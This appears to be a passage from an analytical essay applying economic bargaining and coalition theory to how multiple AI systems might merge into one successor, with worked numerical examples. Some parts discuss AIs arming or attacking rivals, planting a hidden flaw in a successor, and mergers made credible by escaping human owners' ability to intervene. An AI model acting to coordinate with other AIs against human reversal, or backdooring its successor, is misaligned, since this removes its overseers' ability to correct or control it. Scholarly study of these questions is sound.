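When a developer assembles a site, the neighbouring plots that it did not buy can rise in value. *Land-Assembly and Externalities*, a laboratory study, treats this as a source of friction separate from holdout. The same problem arises in company takeovers. The economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart described a raider who would improve a company if it could buy enough shares to control it. Each shareholder would rather keep its shares and benefit from the improvement, so nobody sells at a price that leaves the raider a profit. In Iaryczower and Oliveros's version of this argument, negotiations can break down completely when the shareholders have enough bargaining power.

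In *Coalition Formation*, Ray and Vohra (2013) give a three-player example in which everyone has complete information and coalitions can enforce their agreements. They note that these conditions always lead to an efficient outcome when there are only two players, so the inefficiency in their example comes from the third player.

| Who cooperates | Each member | Each outsider | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
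| All three | 12 | – | 36 |
| Two of the three | 7 | 16 | 30 |
| Nobody | – | 6 | 18 |

Suppose agreements are irreversible. If one player declares that it will stay alone, the other two can cooperate for 7 each or stay separate for 6 each, so they cooperate. The outsider gets 16, more than the 12 it would get in the grand coalition, so the first player with a chance to leave does. The other two can't credibly threaten to stay separate. Doing so would lower the outsider's payoff by 10 and their own by only 1 each, but once the outsider has left, they would gain nothing from it. Side payments don't solve the problem either, because any of the three could leave, and giving each of them 16 to stay would take 48, when the grand coalition produces only 36.

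Now suppose that each agreement lasts for one period. A player who leaves the grand coalition gets 16. In the next period one of the remaining pair ends their agreement, giving up 7 for 6, because it expects all three to come together again at 12 in the period after that. So the player who left gets 16 and then 6, when it could have had 12 and 12. Staying is better if

12 + 12δ > 16 + 6δ

which holds if δ is greater than 2/3. Patient players then keep the grand coalition together, and Ray and Vohra show that it is the only arrangement in which the process can come to rest.

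The result depends on how much a player gains by leaving. If the outsider's payoff is 19 instead of 16, staying requires 12 + 12δ > 19 + 6δ. That would need a δ above 1, so no amount of patience is enough. The players cycle endlessly through three stages. All three cooperate, then one leaves, then the other two separate. The average payoff per player is 12 in the first stage, (19 + 7 + 7)/3 = 11 in the second and 6 in the third. The overall average is 9.67, which is less than the 11 they would average if the pair stayed together for good.

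A merger in Dai's sense is closest to the irreversible case, because the original AIs shut down and a merged pair can't separate to punish the outsider. The pair's successor could still merge with the outsider later, which would raise the total from 30 to 36. If the two sides split the extra 6 evenly, the outsider's share would rise from 16 to 19, while the founders would share 17. The outsider would thus gain first from free riding and then from signing last.

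Ray and Vohra also consider agreements that are binding unless the members consent to change them. In the three-player example, such agreements restore the grand coalition. The pair separates voluntarily, all three players then form a coalition, and afterwards nobody can leave without the others' consent. This remedy doesn't work in general. In one four-player example, every equilibrium in which behaviour depends only on the current situation is inefficient, wherever the players start.

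The number of parties also matters, because a free rider needs the others to stay together. *Coalitional Power and Public Goods* (Ray and Vohra, 2001) models regions that reduce pollution, where each region benefits from everyone's reductions. Each member of a coalition of size s reduces pollution by s units at a cost of s²/2, and coalitions can't change once formed.

| Regions | Payoff if all cooperate | Payoff to a lone outsider | What the others do without it |
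|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | The other region acts alone |
| 3 | 4.5 | 4.5 | Cooperate as a pair |
| 4 | 8 | 9.5 | Cooperate as a trio |
| 5 | 12.5 | 10.5 | Split into one and three |

With four regions, one stays out because the remaining three will cooperate without it. With five, the outsider would get 16.5 if the other four stayed together, but one of them would also leave, so the first region does better by joining. Full cooperation fails with six or seven regions, works with eight, and then fails again until there are thirteen. The exact numbers depend on the cost function, but the example shows that a large group can sometimes discourage free riding because it would fall apart if a member left.

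### Would a merged bloc leave outsiders alone?

These examples assume that an outsider can safely benefit from what the others achieve. A bloc of merged AIs would bring peace among its members, but it could use their combined strength against whoever stayed out.

Suppose that three equally strong AIs contest resources worth 100, and a three-way war would destroy 40 of them. Each AI expects a third of the remaining 60, or 20. Now suppose that two of them merge, and a war between the bloc and the third AI would destroy only 25. If the chance of winning is proportional to strength, the outsider has a one-in-three chance of getting 75, so it expects 25, which is 5 more than before the merger. It would still prefer to join a merger of all three, because an equal share would give it 33.3. But if combining forces brings a larger advantage, so that the chance of winning is proportional to the square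 of strength, the outsider expects only 15, which is 5 less than before the merger. Less fighting among the others is therefore not enough to make free riding worthwhile.

Free riding is more plausible when defence takes few resources, so that the bloc would lose more than it gained by conquering the outsider. It is also more plausible if the bloc's agreed goals rule out attacking outsiders, or if the bloc does something that benefits everyone, such as deterring a common enemy or preventing a war that would destroy them all. A small outsider is in the best position to free ride, because it has little worth taking and the bloc can manage without it. A strong rival is more likely to be necessary to the deal and gives the bloc more reason to attack.

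When a bloc harms outsiders, its members can recruit with smaller offers, because each remaining AI compares them with a worse alternative. Harm can also lead to extortion. In another of Ray and Vohra's examples, three players do best when they all stand alone, but any two can form a partnership that gives both of them less and the third player nothing. If the players can make large upfront payments, the efficient outcome never lasts. Whoever gets the chance forms a bad partnership and waits for the outsider to pay to have it dissolved. Ray and Vohra point out that the problem would disappear if the payment also ended the right to form such partnerships. The example fits alliances better than mergers, because a merged pair can't offer to split up in exchange for payment.

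### Contracts that depend on who else signs

A contract that takes effect only if everyone signs removes the incentive to free ride. In the three-player example, if two players can bind themselves to cooperate only when the third does, the third gets 12 by joining and 6 by staying out, so it joins. The two must be able to bind themselves, because otherwise they would go ahead without the third for 7 each. Such a contract also protects an organiser against paying early signers for a deal that never happens. Roy Chowdhury and Sengupta show that if the buyer purchases only when every seller agrees, patient parties can complete the project at once. The parties then have no reason to delay, but they can still dispute their shares, since any division of the surplus between the buyer and the sellers is possible.

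Iaryczower and Oliveros find that when agents make all the offers, negotiation can still be slow even if nobody is paid until the project is complete, because the agent who completes the set can take whatever surplus is left. In Collins and Isaac's experiment, contingent contracts had no significant effect on the buyer's surplus, while the sellers sent one another more messages about acting as a group. Based on a preliminary analysis, Roy Chowdhury and Sengupta (2008), in *Multi-person Bargaining With Complementarity*, suggest contracts that pay sellers with a stake in the project. A merger is similar in that its members receive a say in the successor's goals.

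An organiser can also set the threshold below full membership, for example at four parties out of five. No single party then has a veto, but one can stay out while the others merge. If the bloc treats outsiders well, each of the five may want to be the one that stays out. Such a contract can fail because everyone expects it to, since a party that thinks too few others will sign gains nothing by signing.

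In 1998 the economist Alex Tabarrok proposed a remedy in which the organiser promises a bonus to everyone who signs, payable only if too few do. A party that expects failure then has a reason to sign, so general refusal is no longer an equilibrium. Marginal Revolution's *Breaking Ground* (2026) reports a test by Tim Cason, Tabarrok and Robertas Zubrickas. Several owners had to agree before a sale could go ahead, and owners who did not sell could earn more than those who did. By the second half of the sessions, the bonus had raised the number of sales by 35%, and groups reached the threshold nearly twice as often as without it.

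In a merger of AIs, whoever promised the bonus would have to be able to deliver it after the merger had failed, when the parties might already be at war. The organiser could place the resources in advance with a third party that everyone trusts, if one exists.

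## Smaller coalitions and the loss of bargaining power

When there are three or more AIs, two of them can merge first and deal with the rest afterwards. This changes how many parties are bargaining and what each can do without the others. An AI may refuse a partial merger because the merger would weaken its position in the next round of bargaining. In other cases, a partial merger is so attractive that its members turn down the grand coalition, a merger of all the AIs.

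### The joint-bargaining paradox

Suppose three AIs can produce a surplus of 1 by merging and nothing in any smaller group. If they are equally placed, each gets 1/3. If two of them merge first, only the bloc and the third AI are left to bargain, and they split the surplus evenly. Each member of the bloc then gets 1/4 instead of 1/3, while the third AI gets 1/2. Harsanyi pointed out in 1977 that a member of a coalition can do worse than someone who bargains alone, and economists call this the Harsanyi paradox or the joint-bargaining paradox.

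The even split comes from the standard model of bargaining under a unanimity rule, which Ray and Vohra set out for n bargainers. They make and reject proposals as in Ray's model, except that whoever rejects one makes the next only with probability μ. With a discount factor of δ, each responder gets

δμ / (1 − δ + δμn)

When δ is close to 1, this is close to 1/n for any μ above zero. Here n is the number of bargainers, so a bloc of two AIs counts as one.

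More generally, if k out of n equal AIs merge, the bloc becomes one of n − k + 1 bargainers, and each founder gets 1/(k(n − k + 1)). The founders lose whenever the bloc has at least two members and leaves at least one AI out, because k(n − k + 1) exceeds n by (k − 1)(n − k). If five out of ten AIs merge first, each founder gets 1/30 instead of 1/10, while each outsider gets 1/6.

The paradox affects the partial mergers that might lead to a full merger, and it gives each AI another reason to want to join last. It is not an argument against a merger that all the AIs sign at once.

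Chae and Heidhues (2001), in *Nash Bargaining Solution with Coalitions and The Joint Bargaining Paradox*, extend the Nash solution to bargaining between groups. They treat a coalition as a single player whose preferences combine those of its members. In this solution, forming a coalition never benefits its members in pure bargaining, where only the whole group can produce anything, but it can benefit them when smaller groups can produce something on their own. In later work, they attributed the loss of bargaining power to the coalition exchanging several "rights to talk" for one.

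Vidal-Puga (2005), in *The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions*, defines the right to talk as the right to make a proposal and asks what happens if coalition members keep it. First, a randomly drawn member of each coalition proposes a division to the other members. A second draw then selects one coalition's proposal, and the other coalitions vote on it. If they reject it, the proposer's coalition may drop out. In an earlier version, every coalition was equally likely to be selected in the second draw. In the new version, a coalition's chance is proportional to its size, so every individual is equally likely to make the final proposal.

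In the three-AI example the bloc's proposal now comes up two times out of three, and Vidal-Puga's formula gives each AI 1/3 again. A simpler calculation shows why. Suppose a random draw picks the proposer in every round and picks the bloc with probability 2/3. If the bloc's expected share is V, it keeps 1 − δ(1 − V) when it proposes and gets δV when the outsider does. So

V = (2/3)(1 − δ(1 − V)) + (1/3)δV

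which gives V = 2/3, or 1/3 for each founder. The paradox disappears, although the founders gain nothing either.

The outsider has no reason to accept this procedure. It gets 1/2 if each bloc has one voice and 1/3 if each founder keeps its own, so the AIs would have to bargain over the rules before bargaining over the surplus. A rule of one voice per founder would also be hard to apply to software, since an AI could split itself into several nominal parties before the talks began.

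### When merging first pays

Two AIs that merge first are in a better bargaining position if they can produce something without the third. Suppose any two of the three AIs can earn p together, all three can earn 1, and one alone earns nothing. If two merge and their bloc then splits the remaining gain evenly with the third, the bloc gets p + (1 − p)/2, and each founder gets (1 + p)/4.

| What a pair can earn alone (p) | Each founder | The outsider |
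|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 1/3 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.10 |

Merging first is better than an equal three-way split when p is more than a third, so no system wants to be the outsider. When p is less than a third, every system wants to be the outsider.

Vidal-Puga reworks an example in which two equal players, who can earn 1 each alone, face a stronger third player. If the two can earn 2.5 together, forming a bloc raises each one's expected payoff from about 1.22 to 1.25, even if the bloc counts as only one player in the bargaining. If private information stops them from earning more than 2 together, a bloc that counts as one player lowers each one's payoff from 1.135 to 1.125, while a bloc that counts as two raises it to 1.167.

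A bloc can also gain because an outsider is unsure what it will accept. *Hanging Together or Being Hung Separately* (Konrad and Cusack, 2013) models a seller with one item for each of two buyers. Each buyer's value for its item is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The seller doesn't know these values and makes take-it-or-leave-it offers. The buyers can deal with the seller separately, as a group in which either can veto both purchases, or as a closer union that pools information and shares the gains equally. The union is the nearest equivalent to a merger. If the buyers' values are independent, the seller's best prices give the following expected payoffs.

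| How the buyers negotiate | Price per item | Seller | Each buyer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separately | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.75 |
| As a group with vetoes | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.148 | 0.59 |
| As a union | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.137 | 0.82 |

The seller charges a group with vetoes less because it loses both sales if either buyer refuses. The buyers gain from the lower price, but five times out of nine neither sale happens. The union does better overall because its combined value varies less than two separate values do, so the seller can set a price that the union usually accepts.

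This advantage depends on the outsider's ignorance, which merging can remove. If the buyers' values always add up to 1, the seller knows what the union will pay, so it charges 1 and takes the whole surplus. Similarly, two AIs with opposed interests could be hard to predict separately but predictable once merged.

### A pair that does not need the third party

Ray and Vohra's simplest example of a coalition that leaves someone out has three players. A player alone earns nothing, any two together earn 1, and all three together earn 1 + e, where 0 < e < 0.5. Efficiency requires all three to cooperate, but the third player adds only e.

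The usual test of stability is whether a division is in the core, meaning that no group could make all its members better off by leaving. Here every pair must receive at least 1, or it would leave. Adding the three conditions counts each player twice, so the total must be at least 1.5. The grand coalition has only 1 + e, so the core is empty. If e is 0.2 and the players split 1.2 equally, each has 0.4, and any two can leave and take 0.5 each. The player left out can then offer one of them 0.6 and keep 0.4, and the other can respond with a better offer.

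An empty core shows that any division is open to challenge, but it doesn't show which coalition forms. To find out, Ray and Vohra let chance pick a ringleader, who chooses a coalition. The members must divide a fraction k of its worth equally, and the ringleader keeps the rest. Including itself among the members, the ringleader gets

- from all three: (1 + e)(1 − 2k/3)
- from a pair: 1 − k/2

It therefore chooses the grand coalition if

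(1 + e)(1 − 2k/3) > 1 − k/2

which simplifies to k < 6e/(1 + 4e).

If e is 0.2, the ringleader prefers a pair to the grand coalition when it must share more than two thirds of the worth equally. If it must share half, it gets 0.8 from the grand coalition and 0.75 from a pair. If it must share everything, it gets 0.4 from the grand coalition and 0.5 from a pair. If e is 0.05, the threshold falls to a quarter. It reaches 1 when e is 0.5, the same value at which the core stops being empty.

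As in Ray's model, a ringleader who can keep all the gains makes the efficient choice, but when bargaining power is equal, including the third player means giving it a large share. Three equally strong AIs may therefore be less likely to merge completely than one dominant AI with two weak partners.

The ringleader's rule is artificial, but ordinary bargaining leads to the same result. Ray and Vohra report that the only equilibrium is for a pair to form if agreements are irreversible and μ is larger than e. The proposer gets a little more than 1/2 of the pair's proceeds if whoever rejects an offer makes the next one, and a little more than 2/3 if the next proposer is drawn at random.

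The same economists have since described a way around this problem. In *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games*, Vohra and Ray (2025) suppose that every group, including one that breaks away, divides its worth by the Nash solution. In the game above, a breakaway pair would have to split its 1 equally, so it would attract only players who currently get less than 0.5. With e = 0.2 again, suppose the three agree on 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2. The third player would gain by leaving with either of the others, but neither of them would gain, because the pair must give each member exactly 0.5 and the third player can't offer more.

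Vohra and Ray prove that an efficient agreement of this kind exists whenever joining forces never reduces what players can earn and coalitions don't affect outsiders. The players must share a norm so firmly that nobody can bid against it, and AIs with different designers may not share one. The norm also doesn't determine which of three identical players gets 0.2. If coalitions do affect outsiders, there may be no stable arrangement that is also efficient.

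### The average-worth condition

The lesson of the three-player game extends to larger groups. Suppose n patient players divide the grand coalition's worth, v(N), through offers and counteroffers. Each partner costs the proposer about v(N)/n, the amount it could expect after rejecting. If the proposer invites only a smaller coalition S with s members, it saves (n − s) × v(N)/n and loses v(N) − v(S). Everyone's joining is therefore in the proposer's interest only if

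v(N)/n ≥ v(S)/s

for every smaller coalition S. Ray and Vohra prove that, with irreversible agreements, the grand coalition can't form at once for every choice of first proposer unless it has the highest average worth per member.

This condition is stricter than having a core. Suppose two strong AIs can earn 80 together, a weak AI can earn 30 with either of them, and all three can earn 100. An AI alone earns nothing. The division 45, 45 and 10 is in the core, since every pair gets more than it could earn by leaving. But the strong pair earns an average of 40 per member, while the grand coalition earns 33.3. Including the weak AI adds 20 to the total, but a strong proposer would have to give it about 33, so the strong AIs merge without it. The weak AI would be happy with 10, but it can't credibly promise to accept that little once it is part of the negotiation.

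The condition can lead identical parties to form separate blocs. Suppose coalitions of one to five AIs are worth 10, 30, 54, 68 and 86. Any two coalitions do at least as well together as apart, and a merger of all five produces the most. However, the average values per member are 10, 15, 18, 17 and 17.2. In a procedure that Ray and Vohra derive for patient players, the coalition with the highest average forms first, and the remaining players then follow the same rule. Three AIs merge and get 18 each, the other two merge and get 15 each, and the total is 84 instead of 86.

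When coalitions affect one another's earnings, a ringleader may make a choice that lowers the total, even if it keeps everything its own coalition earns. Ray and Vohra give an example with six players. Two trios would earn 4 each. But if one trio has formed, the next ringleader can form a pair that earns 5, which leaves one player alone with 0.5 and reduces the first trio's earnings to 2. The first ringleader anticipates this and can't prevent it, so it forms a pair instead. The game ends with two pairs earning 3 each and two single players earning 0.5 each, a total of 7 instead of 8.

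### Merging in steps

All these results assume that a coalition, once formed, can't join a larger one. But two merged AIs could presumably merge again to capture the gains they left behind. In the three-player game with e = 0.2, the pair and the third player can split the missing 0.2 evenly, so each member of the pair gets 0.55 and the third player gets 0.1. In the example with two strong AIs and a weak one, the strong pair earns 80 and splits the remaining 20 evenly with the weak AI, so the strong AIs get 45 each and the weak one gets 10. The five AIs in two blocs can likewise merge to gain their missing 2.

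Renegotiation therefore makes up for much of the inefficiency, but it doesn't restore the division the parties would have reached together. The founders earn more by leaving somebody out at first, so an AI that refuses the grand coalition now may be planning to join it later on better terms. This assumes that the first merger doesn't also change who would win a fight.

Lee (2013), in *Bargaining and Buyout*, studies such a process with complete information. In each period a random draw picks a proposer, who can offer to buy out any group of players with an upfront payment. Those who accept leave the game, and the buyer takes over their resources and their rights. Lee proves that no efficient stationary equilibrium exists (one in which behaviour depends only on who remains and what they own) if three conditions hold:

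- some coalition smaller than the grand coalition has a positive worth;
- at least one player adds something to the grand coalition;
- the discount factor is high enough, though still below 1.

Players sometimes form smaller coalitions first to improve their bargaining position, even coalitions that produce nothing on their own. Lee's example is a labour union. Suppose a firm needs one of two workers to earn 1, and the workers can earn nothing without it. While the workers compete, the firm can play one against the other, and in some models it keeps the entire surplus. If one worker buys out the other, the firm faces a single seller and has to share the surplus, with 1/2 going to the workers' side if bargaining is even. In Lee's wage-bargaining model, workers form a union with positive probability when players are patient enough, and their wage can exceed what an extra worker adds to output.

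Forming the union strengthens the workers' position, whereas merging weakens the AIs' position in the joint-bargaining paradox. Each of the three AIs in the paradox already had a veto, so two that merged gave up one of their vetoes. Neither worker had a veto, because either could replace the other, and they gained one by combining. AIs with similar abilities thus have a reason to merge with each other before they approach anyone else, while AIs that each supply something indispensable have a reason not to. Lee's theorem has an exception for games in which only the full group can produce anything, where the players form the grand coalition immediately, whatever the discount factor.

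The detours waste little value when players negotiate quickly. Lee notes that the players reach an efficient coalition within a finite number of periods, so the loss disappears as δ approaches 1. The theorem also doesn't fit mergers perfectly, because a player who sells in Lee's model leaves with money. An AI that gives up its resources would instead want the buyer to give weight to its goals, so it would still care about everything the buyer does next.

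Merging in stages doesn't always end in a full merger. Ray and Vohra conclude that the ability to renegotiate can restore efficiency when coalitions don't affect outsiders, but not in general, as their four-player example of persistent inefficiency showed. Limits on payments can also stop the process partway. Suppose four AIs are in two pairs and each gets 5. A full merger would give the members of one pair 9 each and the members of the other 4 each, raising the total from 20 to 26. If each member of the first pair can pay a member of the second between 1 and 4, all four gain. If they can't, because neither side has anything the other values or nobody can enforce the payment, the AIs stay in two pairs.

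### Whether the grand coalition forms

In *Does the grand coalition form?*, Heitzig (2026) asks whether a process of repeated agreements must lead to full cooperation. His running example is countries linking their carbon markets. In each period, the players can sign an agreement that covers some of the existing parties and blocs, or end an existing one. Signing requires the consent of everyone covered. In one version of the model, ending an agreement requires the consent of everyone in the affected bloc. In the other, any single member of the agreement can end it. Ending an agreement also ends any larger one built on it.

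The signatories of an agreement divide the gain it creates, measured against the situation just before they signed. The order of signing therefore affects the final shares, as it does in the joint-bargaining paradox. In Heitzig's example, three equal players earn 2.5 each on their own and 4.5 each if all three sign an agreement from the start. If two sign first, they get 3 each, and the outsider, who benefits from their cooperation, gets 4.5. When the outsider then joins, the three divide the extra 3 equally, so the founders end up with 4 each and the latecomer with 5.5.

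Heitzig proves that a grand coalition, once formed, lasts, whatever the discount factor and whichever rule governs exits. If everyone must agree to a break-up, they won't, because the grand coalition has the largest total payoff and its members can't all expect to do better without it. If a single member can leave, none will, because any break-up available inside the grand coalition was already available just before it formed, and a player who preferred it would have chosen it then instead of signing.

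It is less clear whether the players always get there. Subject to a technical condition that excludes exact ties, they can't come to rest anywhere else, because one more agreement covering everybody would raise every player's payoff. So they either reach the grand coalition or go on forever forming and dissolving smaller ones. Heitzig rules out endless cycling in several cases:

- when the discount factor is low, because breaking an agreement then never pays;
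- when there are only three players;
- when each player prefers its worst grand coalition to its best alternative, and break-ups need everyone's consent.

An earlier definition of a worthwhile move had allowed four players, A, B, C and D, to cycle endlessly, with two pairs taking turns to form and dissolve. At one point A and B earned 120 each and C and D earned nothing. A grand coalition signed then would have given A and B 124 each and C and D 4 each. C and D refused because they expected to do better by forming their own pair. As the pairs took turns losing, whichever pair was behind blocked a deal that would have made its loss permanent.

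The final version of the model excludes this cycle. Heitzig proves that no cycle can run on a fixed schedule, because each player's prospects must fall at some point, and a player would rather stay where it is when its prospects are highest. Only a cycle that moves at random could keep the players from forming the grand coalition, and he could neither construct one nor rule it out.

His simulations are more encouraging. He drew several hundred sets of parameters for each of two four-player models, one of public goods and one of competing firms, with discount factors up to 0.99. Every equilibrium he found ended in a grand coalition, though such searches don't prove that a cycle is impossible. In one case, the least efficient of four firms earned 2.28 when nobody cooperated and 4.31 if all four formed a cartel at once. If it let the others form a cartel first, it earned 4.33 while it stayed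 out and 4.97 after it joined. Its delay reduced the others' earnings, but the cartel was complete within two steps.

If the founders of a merger shut down, nobody can dissolve it, so coalitions can only grow and cannot cycle. Under Heitzig's assumptions, n players then reach the grand coalition after at most n − 1 mergers. It is still an open question what happens under the looser arrangements that AIs might try before they commit themselves.

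### Speed and the division of long-run gains

In Heitzig's model the discount factor combines impatience, the length of a period and the chance that negotiations break down altogether. If talks break down with probability b in each period of length t, and r is the rate at which players discount the future, then

δ = (1 − b) × e^(−rt)

Faster negotiation shortens the period and pushes δ towards 1.

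Full cooperation is harder to guarantee when the discount factor δ is close to 1. In a period without full cooperation, the group loses (1 − δ) times the gap between the best total payoff and the current one. With a gap of 10, the loss is 1 when δ is 0.9 and only 0.01 when δ is 0.999, so members lose almost nothing by holding out for a better division. Heitzig's guarantee for low discount factors no longer applies, and he has no general replacement for the case in which gains are divided period by period, any member can leave, and δ is close to 1. He thinks automated negotiation most resembles this case.

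Faster bargaining is a serious problem only if it stops the parties from ever agreeing. Heitzig shows that the total loss depends only on how far payoffs fall short of the best possible in the meantime and on the discounted length of the wait. If the grand coalition is certain to form, the loss from a given wait shrinks as δ approaches 1.

How an agreement divides its gains matters. In the basic model, signatories share the change in their current payoffs. Heitzig also considers a rule under which they share the change in their discounted long-run payoffs, so a country joining a carbon market would count everything that follows from joining, not only this year's costs. Under this rule, signing a grand coalition that would last raises every player's long-run payoff. When break-ups need everyone's consent and current payoffs don't differ too much, players with δ close enough to 1 are certain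 to reach the grand coalition.

The players are also certain to reach the full merger, at any discount factor and under either exit rule, if each agreement must leave its signatories, taken together, no worse off in the long run. No one then gains by breaking an agreement, and the process ends within n − 1 steps. However, a subgroup may still prefer a different move to the full merger. Under the earlier definition, the four-player cycle also survived this rule at a moderate discount factor.

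AIs negotiating a merger would naturally count gains over the long run, since the weights in the successor's goals are permanent. To divide those gains, they would all have to accept the same estimate of what would happen with and without the deal.

Heitzig's results depend on players being able to make side payments of any size at no cost, which is why one more agreement can always leave everyone better off. If payments are limited, as they were for the four AIs stuck in two pairs, some players may lose from a full merger and the process can settle on a smaller arrangement. Grand coalitions would still last once formed. Heitzig conjectures that a limit might even help them form, because the breakaway groups that block a full merger may depend more on large payments than the merger does.

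The model also leaves out private information. All players know the payoffs and share the same correct beliefs about how the process will unfold. Heitzig considers this assumption a more serious weakness than his other main simplification, fixed bargaining weights, and thinks it is especially doubtful for AI agents that different people designed independently.

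## Changing strength and mergers that cannot be undone

Heitzig also takes the rule for sharing gains as given, but the shares that AI systems can insist on may change if some gain strength faster than others. As long as an AI keeps its own resources, it can respond to bad treatment by fighting or withholding cooperation. Once it hands them over, it permanently loses this leverage, and whether its goals are achieved depends entirely on what the successor does. An AI may therefore refuse terms that look fair because it could not defend them after the merger.

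### When a shift in strength rules out a deal

Political scientists have analyzed the underlying problem for states. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, showed that two rational states with the same information can still fight if nothing would hold them to a peaceful bargain after their relative strength changes. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, derived a general condition under which this happens.

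As an invented example, suppose two AIs contest resources that will yield 10 now and 90 later. One AI is growing stronger, with a 30% chance of winning a war now and a 70% chance of winning one later. War destroys 20% of the value still to come, and the winner takes the rest.

| Outcome | Rising AI | Declining AI |
|---|---|---|
| War now | 24 | 56 |
| Merger, shares based on present strength | 30 | 70 |
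| Merger, shares based on future strength | 70 | 30 |
| Best peace for the declining AI without a binding deal | 50.4 | 49.6 |

If the rising AI can wait, it can secure 0.7 × 0.8 × 90 = 50.4 by fighting later. The declining AI can secure 56 by fighting now, so each AI rejects a merger that gives it 30. These amounts total 106.4, so no division of 100 can give both AIs as much as they could secure by fighting.

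Both would prefer a binding deal to war now if it gave the rising AI between 24 and 44. Without a way to bind itself, the rising AI can't credibly promise to accept so little. The most it can offer its rival is all of the first 10 plus 90 − 50.4 = 39.6 of the later 90, because it would later fight rather than accept less than 50.4. That totals 49.6, less than the 56 the declining AI expects from war now, so the declining AI attacks at once.

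Powell's condition for this kind of breakdown is

δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

M₁ and M₂ are what the rising and declining sides can secure by fighting, B is the total value at stake, t is the current period and δ is the discount factor. The left side is the growth in what the rising side can secure, and the right side is the surplus from avoiding war. In the example, the left side is 50.4 − 24 = 26.4 and the right side is 100 − 80 = 20. The shift is too large for any enforceable deal if the rising AI's later chance of winning exceeds about 61%.

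When nearly all the value lies in the future, the condition reduces to Δ(1 − d) > d, where Δ is the increase in the rising side's chance of winning and d is the fraction of the value that war destroys. If war destroys 20%, a shift of more than 25 percentage points is too large for a peaceful deal. If war destroys only 5%, the limit is about 5 points. The speed of the shift also matters, because a slower shift gives the rising AI more to hand over before it happens. If the resources in the example yielded 30 before the shift instead of 10, the rising AI could hand over enough to keep the peace.

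Fearon stresses that the declining side fights because it fears the peace it would have to accept from a stronger rival, not because it expects an attack later. In 1914, German leaders worried about the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but everyone could see that a stronger Russia would have had little reason to keep such a promise. Fearon thinks this made German leaders more willing to risk war, but did not cause the war by itself. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), language models playing simulated nuclear crises also argued for acting before the balance shifted, in every game that involved a power transition.

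In these models the rising side prefers to keep the peace while it grows. In *An Economic Theory of War*, Monteiro and Debs (2018) object that weak but rising states have sometimes started wars, and they cite Germany and Japan in the Second World War. A rising AI might likewise start a conflict rather than wait.

The rising side can sometimes keep the peace by giving up part of its future strength. If the AI in the example could cap its later chance of winning at 60%, it could credibly offer its rival 56.8, just enough to prevent an attack. It would end up with at least 43.2 instead of 24. Fearon notes that the declining side could also solve the problem by binding itself to fight later rather than accept worse terms, although a party that can bind itself this way can use the same ability to make demands.

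A promise backed by a penalty is less reliable. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how the United States could reassure rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They point out that a penalty has to exceed what even an aggressive state would gain by breaking its word, and that sums that look enormous today may look trivial to a country made rich by AI. Intentions can also change, especially when a state is close to dominance. They think reassurance is easier if rivals doubt that the advantage will materialise or that its owner would exploit it. Better forecasting would remove the doubt about whether the advantage will materialise, which would make a deal somewhat harder to reach.

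### A lottery that the loser can ignore

The die roll in Dai's example of two countries fails for a similar reason, even though neither country's strength changes. If country A loses the roll, it still has a 0.9 chance of conquering country B. A war that costs A $1 trillion is worth fighting if the prize is worth more than about $1.1 trillion to A, because 0.9 times the prize then exceeds the cost. The roll doesn't change this calculation, so any country that could credibly threaten war to get into the lottery can credibly threaten war after losing it.

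Powell uses this kind of lottery to correct a common explanation of war, which is that some prizes can't be divided. Drawing lots with the same odds of winning is always less destructive than fighting, so indivisible prizes cause war only when the parties can't commit to accepting the result. He compares this to arbitration, which saves both sides the cost of a trial only if the loser can't go to court anyway.

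AIs that choose the successor's goals by lottery would therefore need to first transfer their resources to a machine that makes the draw and then adopts the winning goal. The lottery is safe only if this transfer is also safe.

### What a finished merger would settle

Powell's mechanism requires parties that can't commit to future divisions, can fight to secure a share, lose value by fighting, and change in relative strength. A complete and binding merger solves this commitment problem because it leaves no separate parties to grow stronger or break their word, and any later growth belongs to the successor.

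On this view, an expected shift in strength is a reason to merge quickly. The rising AI in the example should accept the 30 that its present strength would get it, since its real alternative is a war now that gives it 24. It has reason to hold out for 50.4 only if it thinks its rival won't attack. With complete information and a binding merger, the deadlock disappears.

Remaining separate is also risky. Powell notes that a state may attack if deterring its rival forever would cost more than trying to eliminate the threat. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely would push the United States into war or some form of dictatorship. Two AIs that refuse to merge and arm against each other could have the same reason to attack.

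The reply holds for a merger that nobody can reverse, but the AIs' consent alone doesn't make a merger irreversible. If the AIs have human owners, those owners might take back the resources or alter the successor when the terms no longer suit them. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes that an AI's commitments may be credible only to the extent that humans can't intervene, which gives people a reason to delegate more to AI agents. Human control makes an AI safer, but it also gives a potential partner less reason to rely on the AI's consent to a merger.

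The reply also describes the situation after the merger, and the AIs have to get there first.

### Where a party could defect during the handover

Each stage of the handover procedure described earlier (design, joint construction, gradual transfer and shutdown) gives somebody an opportunity to defect.

While the AIs negotiate the design, the one gaining strength benefits from delay. If merger weights depend on the damage each side could do, both also have a reason to arm during the talks. Supporters of merging answer that nobody needs to build the weapons because the parties can bargain based on the predicted damage, but this works only if they agree on the prediction.

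Building the successor brings each AI's machines and inspectors close to the other's, which may make a surprise attack easier. Fearon compares this kind of problem to two gunslingers who both prefer peace to a gunfight, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. The prospect of future dealings doesn't restrain them, because the victim couldn't retaliate.

Powell gives a threshold for such cases. Suppose attacking first raises a side's chance of winning by f, being attacked first lowers it by f, and war destroys a share d of what is being divided. If the parties are patient, no peaceful division is safe when 2f(1 − d) > d. If war destroys 20%, f has to exceed 12.5 percentage points. Two equal AIs would pass that threshold if each won more than 62.5% of the wars it started and less than 37.5% of the wars the other started. Fearon doubts that states often reach this extreme, and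 thinks that an advantage in striking first usually makes other causes of war worse by leaving fewer stable divisions.

An AI could also plant a hidden flaw in the successor, which raises the separate problem of verifying that a machine matches its builders' description.

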